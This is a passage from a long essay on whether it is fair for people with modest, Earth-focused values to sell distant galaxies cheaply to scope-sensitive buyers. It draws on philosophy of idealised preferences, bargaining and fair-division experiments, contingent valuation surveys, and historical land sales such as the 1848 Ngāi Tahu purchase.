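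If this universe were the size of the real one, the sphere would be less than three parts in 10^26 of the affectable volume. The maximisers give up far more by promising not to gamble than by giving up the land. The gamble would multiply their expected paperclips by 1.2, so they forgo a sixth of what they could have expected. The promise is also the more valuable part of the deal for the protectors, since it removes a 40 percent risk to the teacup. But if the maximisers had no right to gamble with their neighbours' planet, they already owed the protectors this promise, and it may not count as giving them something in exchange.

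The teacup case cannot show whether a price is fair, because the protectors want only the teacup's safety. Once it is safe, they have nothing more to ask for, whereas human sellers could nearly always use a better price.

Nardo thinks his case is the closer analogy because a coming drought is a fact, and the villagers would act differently if they knew it, whereas scope-sensitivity is a property of a utility function. This distinction holds for his aliens, because he has given each species one fixed goal and complete understanding of the deal. It is much less clear for humans, whose indifference to galaxies may come partly from their values and partly from what they have never learned or thought about.

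Another participant claimed to be scope-sensitive and still refused to sell. They would let a buyer have one star, but would want a credible commitment to leave the rest alone before giving up more, and they thought filling the universe with human-like beings would be repulsive. One angry reply can't establish how common this view is, but it shows how easily a buyer could mistake someone who objects to settling the galaxies for someone who doesn't care about them.

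### Telling ignorance from a difference in values

A low asking price can come from either. Let p be the chance, in a seller's opinion, that anyone will ever reach a particular galaxy, and let v be what she would want for it if they could. She will sell for about

p × v

Suppose that Nora and Ines would each sell a galaxy for one house. Nora thinks the chance of reaching it is one in a thousand, and would want a thousand houses for a galaxy within reach. Ines is certain that probes can get there, but asks for only one house because she has no use for a galaxy. The buyer knows that the probes are ready. If he tells them both, Nora's price rises to a thousand houses and Ines's stays at one. A buyer who keeps his forecasts to himself therefore cannot know from a low price that the sellers don't care about galaxies.

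Ordinary moral disputes have a similar structure. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

The test is less clear-cut when learning something changes what a person values. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) lists eight people whose present attitudes might be mistaken. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens, and he would stop caring in this way if he knew. Denny knows that giving $10,000 to an anti-malaria charity would probably save several lives, but he is still inclined to buy a grand piano. He has all the facts, yet he would want to donate if he imagined those lives more vividly. Carlsmith thinks Alfred's is basically the only one of the eight cases that involves a straightforward mistake about how to get what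 one wants.

Many sellers would fall somewhere between Nora and Ines, and what the buyer owes them depends on where they fall. He owes it to a seller like Nora to tell her that the galaxy is within reach, because she thinks she is selling a curiosity but would value it at a thousand houses if she knew. He may have spent a great deal finding this out, and the law does not always require buyers to share such discoveries, but that would be a weak justification for taking most of the universe.

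Suppose next that Nora knows about the probes, but the buyer has a better forecast of when people near Earth will run short of matter. The forecast could be wrong, so he cannot present it as fact. He can show her his reasoning, or take on the risk himself by promising to supply what she needs if the shortage comes.

She might also know everything he knows and still be unmoved by the numbers. Some estimates of how many lives the reachable universe could support are around 10^40. 5 × 10^39 looks much like 10^40, but it is half as many lives. Nardo doubts that a poor grasp of numbers explains much, because scientists understand magnitudes and are not scope-sensitive either. But a scientist can use exponents correctly and be as unmoved by them as Denny is by the malaria figures, and some experiments suggest that insensitivity to numbers is at least partly an error. The buyer should therefore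 do more than state the figures. He could describe the same offer in several ways, for example as two and a half galaxies for each person alive, and see whether her answer changes. If it does, her agreement to any one version means little.

Nora's beliefs may conflict. She says that every happy life matters equally, wherever it is, but also that a galaxy full of happy lives is worth less to her than a house. The buyer can point out the conflict, but he shouldn't decide for her which belief to give up, because he profits if she stops believing that all happy lives matter equally.

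Her views might instead be consistent but untested. Nobody has lived in a society that owned galaxies, and she might come to want a galaxy only after living in such a society, as people sometimes want a garden only after they have had one. She can't find this out in advance, however much information she has. The buyer can give her time and a right to buy the galaxy back at the original price.

Ines is the case furthest from ignorance. She knows the facts, has thought about the numbers, and prefers the house. The buyer doesn't need to explain what she is giving up, but he still owes her a fair price, because people can understand a trade perfectly and be underpaid.

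*Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith's essay on what he means by "nice", describes an imaginary society where nobody lacks information. One group of citizens loves paperclips and spends its money making them. They are kind, law-abiding and unusually productive, and all their transactions are consensual, fully informed and mutually beneficial. They gradually gain control of most of the future's resources, while everyone else keeps a secure home that is very large by today's standards.

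Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. But he thinks it would be very different from killing people and taking their things, and more like one country beating another to uninhabited land. His complaint is about what the winners build, so the case gives little support to the charge of exploitation. A commenter on the essay objected that the paperclip example is designed to make unfamiliar values look worthless, when people can often see some beauty in things they would never have made themselves. If the winners filled the galaxies with strange music, the result might seem much less wasteful, though the deals that led to it would be as fair or unfair as before.

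The buyer's duties to Nora would all be small burdens compared with what he stands to gain. The critic who described the drought suggested not buying the stars yet. If other people don't care about the stars, they won't compete for them, and everyone can divide them fairly later. Little would be lost by waiting, since the radius of the reachable region shrinks by about one light year a year, which puts three or four of the 20 billion galaxies out of reach. A thousand years of reflection would lose about 3,600. The larger danger is that somebody less patient would launch probes in the meantime.

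### People as they are, or as they might become

Nardo also asks whether buyers should negotiate with people as they are or with an idealised version of them. He used to believe that some process of idealisation would show how to treat a person. Now he suspects that the idea of an ideal version is nonsense, and finds it a patronising way to treat people. He credits Carlsmith's essay on idealised values with changing his mind.

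Carlsmith criticises the view that a person's idealised preferences determine what is valuable for that person. This view needs a way to choose the process of idealisation, and he finds problems with all three ways he considers.

The choice might rest on something independent of the person's attitudes, such as full information. But a being with full information would be very strange. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world consists of complex patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe warns him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake, but cannot explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand. It isn't obvious that Carlsmith should listen. If he had learned things in a different order, he might also have become a different galaxy Joe with different values, and knowing all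 the facts would still not settle what either of them should want.

The process could instead be the one the person now favours. But people's views about how to reflect can conflict or be mistaken. Someone might favour a process that fixes their beliefs early and leaves them permanently ignorant. The last option is to use the process the person would choose after idealisation. This is circular, and nearly any process could pass, including brainwashing that leaves the victim grateful for it.

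In a more ordinary example, Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. If you are an altruist and learn that it would convert you too, it is hard to say whether reading it would make you better informed or corrupt you. A book about population ethics might do something similar to a person who now loves only Earth.

Someone who would refuse to read the novel might also welcome the firewalls in *Stratified Utopia*. Nardo wants the firewalls to stop people in the outer regions from offering trades or arguments that could change values further in. The sellers could reasonably ask for this protection, but if the buyers imposed it, it would also keep the sellers from learning that they had sold for too little.

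Forethought also doubts that reflection would lead everyone to the same values. Two people who start together and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. People today have done little moral reflection, so their present agreement is little evidence of where they would end up. Even the buyers' values are unsettled. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* points out that hedonistic utilitarians still have to decide exactly which kind of experience is best.

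A participant in another forum discussion was more confident, writing that it would be shocking if a significant number of people, correctly idealised, placed no value on what could be made from galaxies. Carlsmith's argument casts doubt on the idea that there is a correct idealisation. The prediction could still be right, since many different kinds of reflection might lead people to care about galaxies.

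Carlsmith concedes that a person's possible idealised selves may agree on some things. For example, none of the plausible ones would want to spend everything on eating bricks. Similarly, people who can't decide on the best voting procedure can still all reject one that makes everybody lose horribly.

The cheap sale seems to be a case of this kind. The seller's possible future selves disagree about whether to sell. One still loves only Earth, another wants galaxies as much as the buyers do, and a third wants to leave every galaxy untouched. But none of them would sell the distant resources for 0.6 percent of the nearby region if they knew the buyers would pay half of it. This condition is demanding, because ordinary buyers don't reveal the most they would pay. Anyone who uses full information as a test of fairness has to decide which facts the seller is entitled to.

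### Regret that the buyer can foresee

We can refuse to idealise people and still consider how they are likely to change. Imagine a young woman who sells a dealer her grandmother's letters for a small sum, knowing exactly what they are. The dealer knows that many people who sell such letters at 20 come back at 50, desperate to have them, and he plans to charge her ten times as much when she does. He takes advantage of her even though he fully respects her present values. How often people regret such sales is a fact, so if he hides it, he acts like the person who hid the drought.

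Predictions that people would regret selling a galaxy rest on theory, because nobody has experience of it. But the possibility is not remote. Nardo gives only a 45 percent chance that people with ordinary values and people with exotic ones will still want different resources when the division takes place, though changes of mind are only one of the reasons he lists.

His example with two regions shows how much the terms of the trade matter if the Earth-loving side might later adopt the exotic side's values. When it receives the whole nearby region, it gains 49.5 units of utility if its values stay the same and loses 49.5 if they change, so the trade is a good bet as long as a change is less likely than not. In the trade where it gains only 0.1 if its values stay the same, it loses almost 50 if they change, so a one in 500 chance of change is enough to make the trade a bad bet. These calculations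 give a person's present and future values equal weight, which someone loyal to her present values might reject.

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay about niceness, Wei Dai discusses whether humans should share the universe with AI systems that have different values. He argues that people should keep resources until they have reflected fully, because they can always hand them over later. Carlsmith replies that the same reasoning would allow a small group to withhold power from the rest of humanity until it had worked out its own values. Wei Dai answers that a group that does this invites conflict, and that small groups trying to solve morality by themselves have a poor record. These arguments support postponing any permanent sale of galaxies, but not letting the prospective buyers hold everything in the meantime.

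### Wanting little because little was on offer

A person can know all the facts, never change her mind, and still want little because she never expected much. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) explains them with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster contrasts the fox, who doesn't notice his tastes changing, with people who deliberately train themselves to want only what they can have, as the Stoics did. Those people tend to think more highly of what is within reach, rather than less of what isn't, as the fox does. A seller who loves her valley is therefore less suspect than one who says other galaxies would be dreary anyway.

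The economist Amartya Sen uses a 1944 survey as an example of how expectations can affect what people report. The survey, taken near Calcutta the year after the great Bengal famine, asked widows and widowers about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of the widows. Sen did not believe the widows were so much healthier. He thought that deprived people often learn to accept their condition as normal.

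Martha Nussbaum describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, yet they did not see this as a reason to protest. After a government programme reached them, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

Sen and Nussbaum can both appeal to a standard beyond what people say they want. Doctors can measure malnutrition, and everybody needs clean water. It is much harder to argue that someone with one galaxy is deprived because she doesn't have two. Modest prospects also don't fully explain her lack of interest, since utilitarians grew up with no more hope of owning a galaxy than anyone else, yet they want billions.

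The worry is more serious when it concerns how much people need near home. Someone who has never seriously expected to live for centuries, or to have more than a small house, may ask for too little. In the single-stock example, suppose the bounded party is used to scarcity and bargains as if the number in its exponent were 100, although with better prospects it would have been 10. Nash's rule gives it 4.6 percent of the resources. It expects to be 99 percent satisfied, but once its wants grow to match its new circumstances, it is only 37 percent satisfied. Bargaining on those later wants would have given it 21.8 percent of the resources.

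One objection is that every preference has a history, so anyone allowed to discount adapted preferences can find an excuse to discount whatever they dislike. Forethought mentions the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, when the church was under intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and it would be absurd to tell one of them that her disapproval doesn't count because of how it began. The buyers' values have a history too, since a utilitarian might never have wanted the galaxies without reading certain books and having certain friends.

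In the forum dispute, the person who would sell only one star called Nardo patronising, and Nardo answered that it would be more patronising to tell scope-insensitive people that they may not trade. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for her own good, so a ban would be paternalistic if its purpose were to protect contented people from their own contentment. But a buyer who shares his forecasts, waits, or pays more than the seller asks does not interfere with her choice, because she can still sell. Suspicion about where her wants came from is a good reason to offer such terms, but it does not entitle anyone to decide that she wants galaxies after all.

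That entitlement would endanger the sellers. A utilitarian who believed that everyone would become a utilitarian after enough reflection could conclude that the sellers' ideal selves would give the galaxies away, and then take them without paying. A guess about what a seller would want on reflection can give a buyer reason to wait or improve the offer, but the buyer still needs the seller's actual consent.

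## Experiments on fair division and on insensitivity to numbers

Philosophers invented most of the cases discussed so far and relied on their own judgments about them. Economists and psychologists have put similar problems to students and members of the public, sometimes with real money at stake. Their experiments, which involve fruit, lottery tickets and birds, give some idea of what people consider fair when two parties want different things. They also help show whether people who ignore large numbers are expressing a value or making a mistake.

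### Dividing fruit by needs, tastes and beliefs

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University, aged 18 to 23, who answered the question at the end of their entrance examination. Each respondent saw only one version of the question. In the first version, Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. Both men want the fruit only for the vitamin, and they cannot trade afterwards. Jones resembles people who have little use for anything beyond the nearby region, and Smith resembles a buyer who can use matter anywhere.

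Two other versions kept these numbers but changed what they meant. In one, Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents for either. In the other, the men merely hold different beliefs about how much vitamin the fruits contain, and nobody knows the truth. The percentages choosing each division were:

| Division | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122) | Beliefs (145) |
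|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each fruit to each man | 8 | 9 | 34 |
| Jones 6 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Jones 8 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 82 | 28 | 51 |
| Jones 9 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| Jones 12 grapefruit, Smith 12 avocados | 2 | 35 | 7 |

When the men had different needs, most people gave Jones eight grapefruit, which provides each man with 800 milligrams. Only 2 percent gave Jones all the grapefruit, which would provide him with 1,200 milligrams and Smith with 600. That division has the highest total, and Dworkin's auction would also produce it. It became the most popular answer when the men differed in taste instead.

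In Nardo's example with two regions, these principles don't conflict, because giving each side its whole preferred region both maximises total satisfaction and leaves the sides equally satisfied. The cheap sale does neither, so people who hold either principle would have reason to reject it.

The principles do conflict when there is only one stock of resources, because the linear party needs much more to be equally satisfied. Yaari and Bar-Hillel tested something similar by making Smith benefit less from each fruit. When his body extracted only 20 milligrams, 82 percent of 146 respondents raised his share from four grapefruit to eight, which kept the men equal. When he would pay only 20 cents a pound, 6 percent of 102 respondents compensated him like this, and 47 percent gave him no grapefruit.

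This suggests that people will make up for a poor metabolism but not for a taste that is hard to satisfy. Even for needs there was a limit, since the share of respondents who equalised the vitamin fell to 38 percent when Smith's body extracted only 9.1 milligrams. It is also unclear whether a utilitarian's wish for galaxies is a taste. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention Dworkin's example of a sculptor who requires expensive materials, a requirement that could count as a need, a taste or something else.

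The answers about beliefs are harder to defend. Half the respondents chose the division that gives each man 800 milligrams by his own estimate, although the two estimates contradict each other. A group of 44 economists and graduate students, who had several weeks to think, answered similarly. In a related problem, a man leaves $1,000 to two sons who are not on speaking terms. One is sure the estate is worth $1,200, and the other is sure it is worth $800. Of 62 respondents, 52 percent gave the sons $500 each, and 48 percent gave $600 to the first and $400 to the second, so that each would think he had half. The second son, like Nora with her galaxy, would accept less because of a mistake.

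Another version of the problem supports the earlier complaint that bargaining rules ignore the goods themselves. In this version, avocados and grapefruit contain different vitamins. Smith needs only the avocado vitamin, while Jones needs the grapefruit vitamin and some of the avocado vitamin to absorb it. The men can achieve exactly the same amounts of benefit as in the first problem. But only 37 percent of 110 respondents chose equal benefits, compared with 82 percent before, and 38 percent chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith.

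These respondents were dividing a windfall that belonged to nobody, and they had nothing to gain or lose. Yaari and Bar-Hillel say they have no evidence that people would divide real goods in the same way. They still think theories of justice should be tested against such judgements, though they accept that a good enough theory could eventually override some of them.

### Bargaining for unequal prizes

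People who bargain for themselves also compare what each side gets. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe an experiment by Nydegger and Owen that closely resembles the earlier example with poker chips. Ten pairs of undergraduates divided 60 chips, each worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other. Nash's rule predicts 30 chips each if the players value money linearly. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the player whose chips were worth less, so both received 40 cents.

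A defender of Nash could object that nobody knew these players' utilities. Roth and Malouf had avoided this problem in an experiment published in 1979. Their players bargained over lottery tickets, each giving a one percent chance of winning a cash prize. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. Since a player either won the prize or didn't, utility was proportional to the number of tickets, and Nash's rule predicted an even split whatever the prizes were.

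In one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75, and the players bargained anonymously at separate computer terminals. The player with the smaller prize got an average of about 49 percent of the tickets in the eight pairs where each player knew only their own prize, and about 67 percent in the 11 pairs where both players knew both prizes. Equal expected winnings would have required 75 percent.

In a later experiment, the prizes were chips that players could exchange for money. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, report that players who knew how many chips the other player could win, but not what those chips were worth, still split the tickets about evenly. Telling a seller that the buyer will get 20 billion galaxies may be equally unhelpful, because she would also need some idea of what a galaxy is worth to him.

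Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested how each player's knowledge of the prizes affected agreements. One player in each pair could win $20 and the other $5. According to Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, agreements clustered around an even split of the lottery tickets when the $5 player did not know the other prize. When the $5 player did know, a second cluster appeared in which that player got 80 percent of the tickets, which made the two players' expected winnings equal. Whether the $20 player knew both prizes made little difference to this pattern.

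Knowledge also made agreement harder. *Nash Bargaining*, a set of Stanford University lecture slides, gives failure rates for all eight versions of the experiment. When neither player could be sure what the other knew, talks failed 33 percent of the time if only the $5 player knew both prizes, and 8 percent of the time if neither knew the other's prize. A $20 player who honestly doubted that the other prize was so small could sound just like one who was bluffing. When players were unsure what the other knew, informed $5 players got better terms, but more of their talks failed, so on average they earned no more than uninformed ones.

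In another version, both players knew that only the $20 player had seen both prizes. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, notes that the $20 players usually refused to reveal their prize. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most still settled for half the tickets. Crawford thinks they didn't want to risk ending up with nothing. Someone who knew only that they had agreed might wrongly conclude that they found the terms fair.

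What people will accept also depends on what they are used to. Roth and Schoumaker found that players given different expectations obtained different payoffs. According to Stanford University's description, the prizes were $40 and $10, and each player played 25 games, the first 15 against a computer without knowing it. In one group, the computer insisted on 75 to 80 percent of the tickets against players with the $40 prize and accepted as little as 20 percent against players with the $10 prize. In another, it led both kinds of player to expect about half. The players then bargained with members of their own group, and each could see how the other had fared in the last few games. Their agreements could be stable and acceptable to both sides but still reflect a history that the experimenters had invented.

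### When only the buyer knows what is at stake

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In *Information in Ultimatum Games* (Croson, 1996), Harvard students divided $10. Proposers offered an average of $4.50 when the responder knew the total (28 offers) and $3.57 when only the proposer knew it (26 offers). Responders rejected 7 percent of offers when they knew the total and 4 percent when they didn't, so proposers could keep more of the money from uninformed responders with little risk of refusal.

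Croson also varied how proposers stated their offers. When responders knew the total but received the offer as a percentage, they rejected 21 percent of offers, and the minimum they said they would accept averaged $3.23, compared with $2.11 when the offer was in dollars. The rejection rates are based on only six refusals of percentage offers and two of dollar offers, but the difference in stated minimums was statistically significant. An offer of the whole Milky Way can also be described as an offer of one galaxy in 20 billion, and people might well respond differently to the two descriptions.

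A larger and more recent experiment found a similar effect of secrecy. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, had 374 people trade as buyers and sellers for 30 rounds. Each buyer made a single offer for a good that was worth 70 or 90 units to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30 units to produce. When both sides knew the good's value and cost, the buyer's share of the surplus exceeded the seller's by about 10 percentage points in the last ten rounds. The gap was about 20 points when one side lacked information and 25 when both did.

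Buyers who valued the good at 90 made low offers to uninformed sellers, as if it were worth only 70 to them, and the sellers accepted. Anyone buying galaxies would have the same incentive to hide how much they wanted them. Sellers in the experiment earned more when they were informed. Being informed never helped buyers, and it left them worse off when the seller was informed too. Huang and colleagues also found that sellers were more willing to accept an unfair offer from a buyer who could not have known it was unfair, which seems reasonable.

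In an ultimatum game with 1,370 participants, 53 percent chose not to find out whether the offer they received was unfair. They rejected only 6 percent of unfair offers, while those who chose to find out rejected 39 percent. A seller who declined to learn what the buyer stood to gain might be content, but her contentment would be little evidence that the price was fair.

All these sums are small, and people may behave differently when more is at stake. In 2011, Andersen and colleagues tested this in poor villages in India, where they could afford to offer sums that were very large by local standards. Responders became less willing to reject low offers as the stakes rose, because rejecting them meant giving up more money. If the same is true of land near Earth, people could accept terms for it that they would reject in a game for $10.

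### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known evidence that insensitivity to numbers can be a mistake comes from a survey about birds. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. (Contingent valuation means asking people what they would pay for something that has no market price.) One group read that 2,000 birds were dying each year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

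A bounded value could produce answers like these. The function r/(r + s) introduced at the start fits the first and last amounts if s is about 200 birds. But someone who valued birds this way would think saving the first 200 mattered as much as saving the next 199,800, and few people would defend this after thinking about it.

However, the answers may not measure how much people value birds. A respondent who thought that 200,000 birds mattered a hundred times as much as 2,000 would have had to offer $8,000 to show it, and most households need that money for other things. Limited money cannot explain why the amounts barely rose, but it does mean that someone who cares about the number of birds need not offer a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many.

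Critics also blamed the survey. It described the three losses as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent of the bird population, so people who focused on the percentages had little reason to give very different answers. The researchers recruited respondents in shopping malls and had them name their own amounts, which many economists consider harder than saying yes or no to a stated price. Others have suggested that a question about a small number of birds implies that the birds are rare. A person might reasonably pay more to save the last 10,000 birds of one species than a billion from a species with several billion left.

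Large legal claims depended on the method. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, a survey estimated that Americans would be willing to pay about $3 billion in total to avoid a similar spill. Another estimate, which counted only the recreation days lost in Prince William Sound, came to $4 million. If respondents would have given the same answers about a spill a tenth as large, the $3 billion figure would be poor evidence of the damage.

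Later surveys have found some sensitivity to scale. After the *Deepwater Horizon* spill in 2010, researchers told some people about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, and told others about these plus harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018) reports that people would pay more to prevent the larger set of harms, though not a great deal more. Since the larger set added new kinds of harm, the result doesn't show how people would value ten times as many dead birds.

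A stricter test asks whether the amounts add up. If A and B are two improvements, a consistent person's answers should satisfy

value of A + value of B once A is done = value of A and B together

Someone could offer more for both improvements than for one and still fail this test. Desvousges, Mathews and Train applied it in 2015, and Whitehead (2024) continues a long dispute with them over the results. Whitehead admits one mistake in an earlier criticism but says correcting it changes none of his conclusions. He says the other 11 "mistakes" they accuse him of are mostly standard practice.

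A buyer could take advantage of sellers who fail the adding-up test. Suppose a seller asks one house for a lot of any size, whether it contains one galaxy or a billion. A buyer who wants 20 billion galaxies could pay 20 houses for 20 equal lots, or one house if he bought them all at once. The seller could avoid this by considering both offers together before agreeing to either.

### Seeing the quantities together

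In the bird survey, each person saw only one number, so nobody could notice that they were treating very different numbers alike. Kogut and Ritov found in 2005 that seeing the options side by side can reverse people's choices. People gave more to a single identified victim than to a group of victims when they considered the two separately, but preferred to help the group when they had to choose between them. Many of them presumably cared about the number of victims but overlooked it when they had nothing to compare it with.

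Cameron and Payne (2011) found another reason why people show little concern for large groups. In their experiments, people felt less compassion for several victims than for one only if they expected to be asked for a donation. They seem to have suppressed their feelings to avoid the cost of helping. If so, their weaker compassion did not reflect a settled view about how much the additional victims mattered.

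A side-by-side comparison isn't always more accurate, since it can make people choose the larger number just because they think they are supposed to. It also can't show how much the larger number should count. Someone who prefers helping eight people to helping one might still think a second billion galaxies adds almost nothing to the first.

Another limit, identified by Vinding (2022) in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, is that these studies compare different amounts of the same thing, such as more or fewer victims of one illness. Vinding defends the view that no amount of mild discomfort can be worse than one case of extreme suffering, and argues that the studies do not refute such judgements about different kinds of harm. By the same reasoning, the bird survey gives little reason to doubt someone who says that no number of distant galaxies could make up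 for losing Earth. The survey is more of a problem for someone who, like Nora, says that every happy life matters equally.

Vinding adds that numbers matter more when the facts are uncertain. Among a vast number of lives that appear only mildly uncomfortable, some will probably contain extreme suffering. A person who gains nothing from more happy galaxies could therefore still have good reason to care how many galaxies a buyer settles, because settling more of them makes it more likely that something terrible happens in one.

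Nobody seems to have surveyed people on how they would divide the galaxies. A useful survey would ask one group about a single galaxy, another about billions, and a third about both, and would tell some respondents how much the buyer stands to gain. Large differences between the groups would be a reason to distrust a low asking price. But even if most people gave the same answer in every version, they could be wrong about what is fair. The economists may have been wrong in this way when they gave Jones and Smith equal amounts of a vitamin that at least one of the two was mistaken about.

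## Land sales, treaties and share schemes later judged unfair

Some historical deals had far more at stake than those experiments. Governments have bought or divided regions that one side hardly knew or seemed not to value, and courts have sometimes reviewed the terms a century later. Most of these deals involved several wrongs, such as a broken promise and a low price. They are a reason to object to a galaxy deal only if that deal shares the wrong that made them unfair.

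### Twenty million acres for £2,000

In June 1848 the British Crown bought about 20 million acres of New Zealand's South Island from Ngāi Tahu, the Māori tribe that lived there. It paid £2,000, or one pound for every 10,000 acres. The Waitangi Tribunal (1991) examined the sale in *The Ngai Tahu Report 1991*. The tribunal hears complaints that the Crown broke the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement in which Māori ceded sovereignty in exchange for protection of their authority over their lands.

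The tribe had first wanted £10,000 but had recently come down to about £5,000. Henry Kemp, the Crown's negotiator, offered less than half of that, and the talks stalled. The next evening he told one of the chiefs that if they wanted the money they should follow him on board his ship, and they signed the following day. They had no other buyer. According to *Te tango whenua* (Boast, 2008), only the Crown could acquire land from Māori for most of the period from 1840 to 1865. Some historians have noted that this let the government buy cheaply and resell to settlers at a profit.

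The sellers thought they were keeping some of their land. Under the Māori text of the deed, they kept their homes and their "mahinga kai", and the governor would set aside more land for them after a survey. Kemp translated "mahinga kai" as "plantations", but to Ngāi Tahu, who lived largely by hunting, fishing and gathering, it meant any place where they got food, including eel weirs and forests full of birds. The tribunal thought it very likely that the two sides understood the phrase differently.

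Kemp had orders to mark out the tribe's reserves before anyone signed, but he didn't, and blamed the winter weather. Another official, Walter Mantell, marked them out later that year. He refused to count anything except gardens as mahinga kai, and turned down repeated requests for a strip of land from coast to coast. The tribe ended up with 6,359 acres, about ten acres a person and 0.03 percent of the block. Mantell later admitted that he had got the reserves "reduced as much as possible".

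His superiors approved. One of them, Lieutenant-Governor Edward Eyre, had already complained that Kemp should not have recognised the tribe's title to vast tracts that its members had never used and, he supposed, had mostly never seen. Some people make a similar argument about galaxies, that those who stay home hardly care about the rest of the universe. Eyre was wrong about Ngāi Tahu, who had trails through the interior, gathered food there and crossed it to fetch greenstone from the west coast. The modern claim is more plausible because nobody has been to another galaxy, but a buyer who makes it is still guessing what the sellers value.

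The Crown's defence of the low price was that settlement would greatly raise the value of whatever land Māori kept. Lord Normanby had instructed the governor, William Hobson, to buy land very cheaply on this theory. Such an exchange could be fair only if the sellers kept plenty of land. The tribunal concluded that Ngāi Tahu lost twice, because they received a nominal price and then had almost no land left to rise in value.

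The tribunal rejected some of the complaints. Ngāi Tahu witnesses said decades later that they had sold only the eastern plains, but the tribunal found that the sale ran to the west coast. It also rejected the claim that an earlier Crown purchase from a rival tribe had put unfair pressure on the sellers. It mainly faulted the Crown for failing to provide what Kemp had promised. It thought the Crown would largely have met its obligations under the deed by leaving the tribe its fisheries and extensive areas of good land, even without a permanent right to forage over all the land it had sold.

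This part of the case counts against any galaxy deal in which the buyers draw the boundary after the sellers have signed, but much less against one that leaves the sellers the entire Milky Way, in words both sides understand the same way.

Estimates of how much the Crown underpaid vary widely. In 1920 a commission estimated that 12.5 million acres of the land had been worth £76,125 in 1848, so the Crown's £2,000 was less than 3 percent of that value. A valuer whose figures the Crown gave to the tribunal put just 220,000 acres at £205,000, about 150 times as much per acre. Differences in the quality of the land presumably explain part of the gap. The 1920 commission recommended £354,000 in compensation, including interest and costs, and in 1944 Parliament provided for £300,000 in 30 annual payments.

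### When a price is unconscionable

By 1868 American Indian tribes had given up nearly two billion acres in 370 treaties and had 140 million acres left. In 1817 President James Monroe had told Congress that "the earth was given to mankind to support the greatest numbers" and that no people had a right to withhold from others more land than it needed for its own support and comfort. Total utilitarians could make nearly the same argument about galaxies.

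Congress created the Indian Claims Commission in 1946 to settle the resulting grievances. According to the Commission's *Final Report* (1978), a tribe could ask it to revise a treaty because of fraud, duress, a mistake by one or both sides, or "unconscionable consideration". A tribe could also complain that the government had failed to deal fairly and honourably. These were separate grounds, so a tribe could win on price alone, even if nobody had lied to it or threatened it.

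The Court of Claims, which heard appeals, ruled in 1956 that a price was unconscionable if it was so far below the land's value that "the disparity shocks the conscience". It admitted it had no exact formula. In a later case, the court and the Commission agreed that less than half the true value was too little.

One of the larger awards was for land in Michigan. In *Bay Mills Indian Community v. The United States of America* (1971), the Indian Claims Commission valued about 13.5 million acres that the Ottawa and Chippewa had ceded, nearly all of them in 1836, at $12.1 million. The government had paid $1.8 million, so the Commission awarded the tribes the difference, about $10.3 million, without interest for the intervening 135 years. The 1836 treaty, as negotiated, gave the tribes permanent reservations. Before approving it, the Senate limited these to five years, or longer if the government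 allowed, in return for $200,000.

The same decision covered a small tract with gypsum deposits, ceded in 1820. The Indian Claims Commission also ruled on an 1832 sale by the Potawatomi, and *Crow Tribe of Indians v. United States* (1960) gives the Commission's figures for an 1868 treaty. The last row of the table covers a sale in Oklahoma.

| Sale | Payment | Later valuation | Payment as share of value |
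|---|---|---|---|
| Gypsum tract, 1820 | $599 | $1,116 | 54% |
| Potawatomi, 1832 | $343,742 | $2,153,295 | 16% |
| Ottawa and Chippewa, 1836 | $1.8 million | $12.1 million | 15% |
| Crow, 1868 | under 5.4 cents an acre | 40 cents an acre | under 14% |
| Sac and Fox, 1890 | $1.23 an acre | at least $3 an acre | at most 41% |

The Commission found even the price of the gypsum tract unconscionable, although it was slightly more than half the tract's value. The sellers in the cheap sale of distant resources get only 1.2 percent of the competitive price, a smaller share than any in the table. The buyers could not defend the price by arguing that the sellers cared little for distant galaxies, because this test compares the price with the land's market value, regardless of how much the owner values it.

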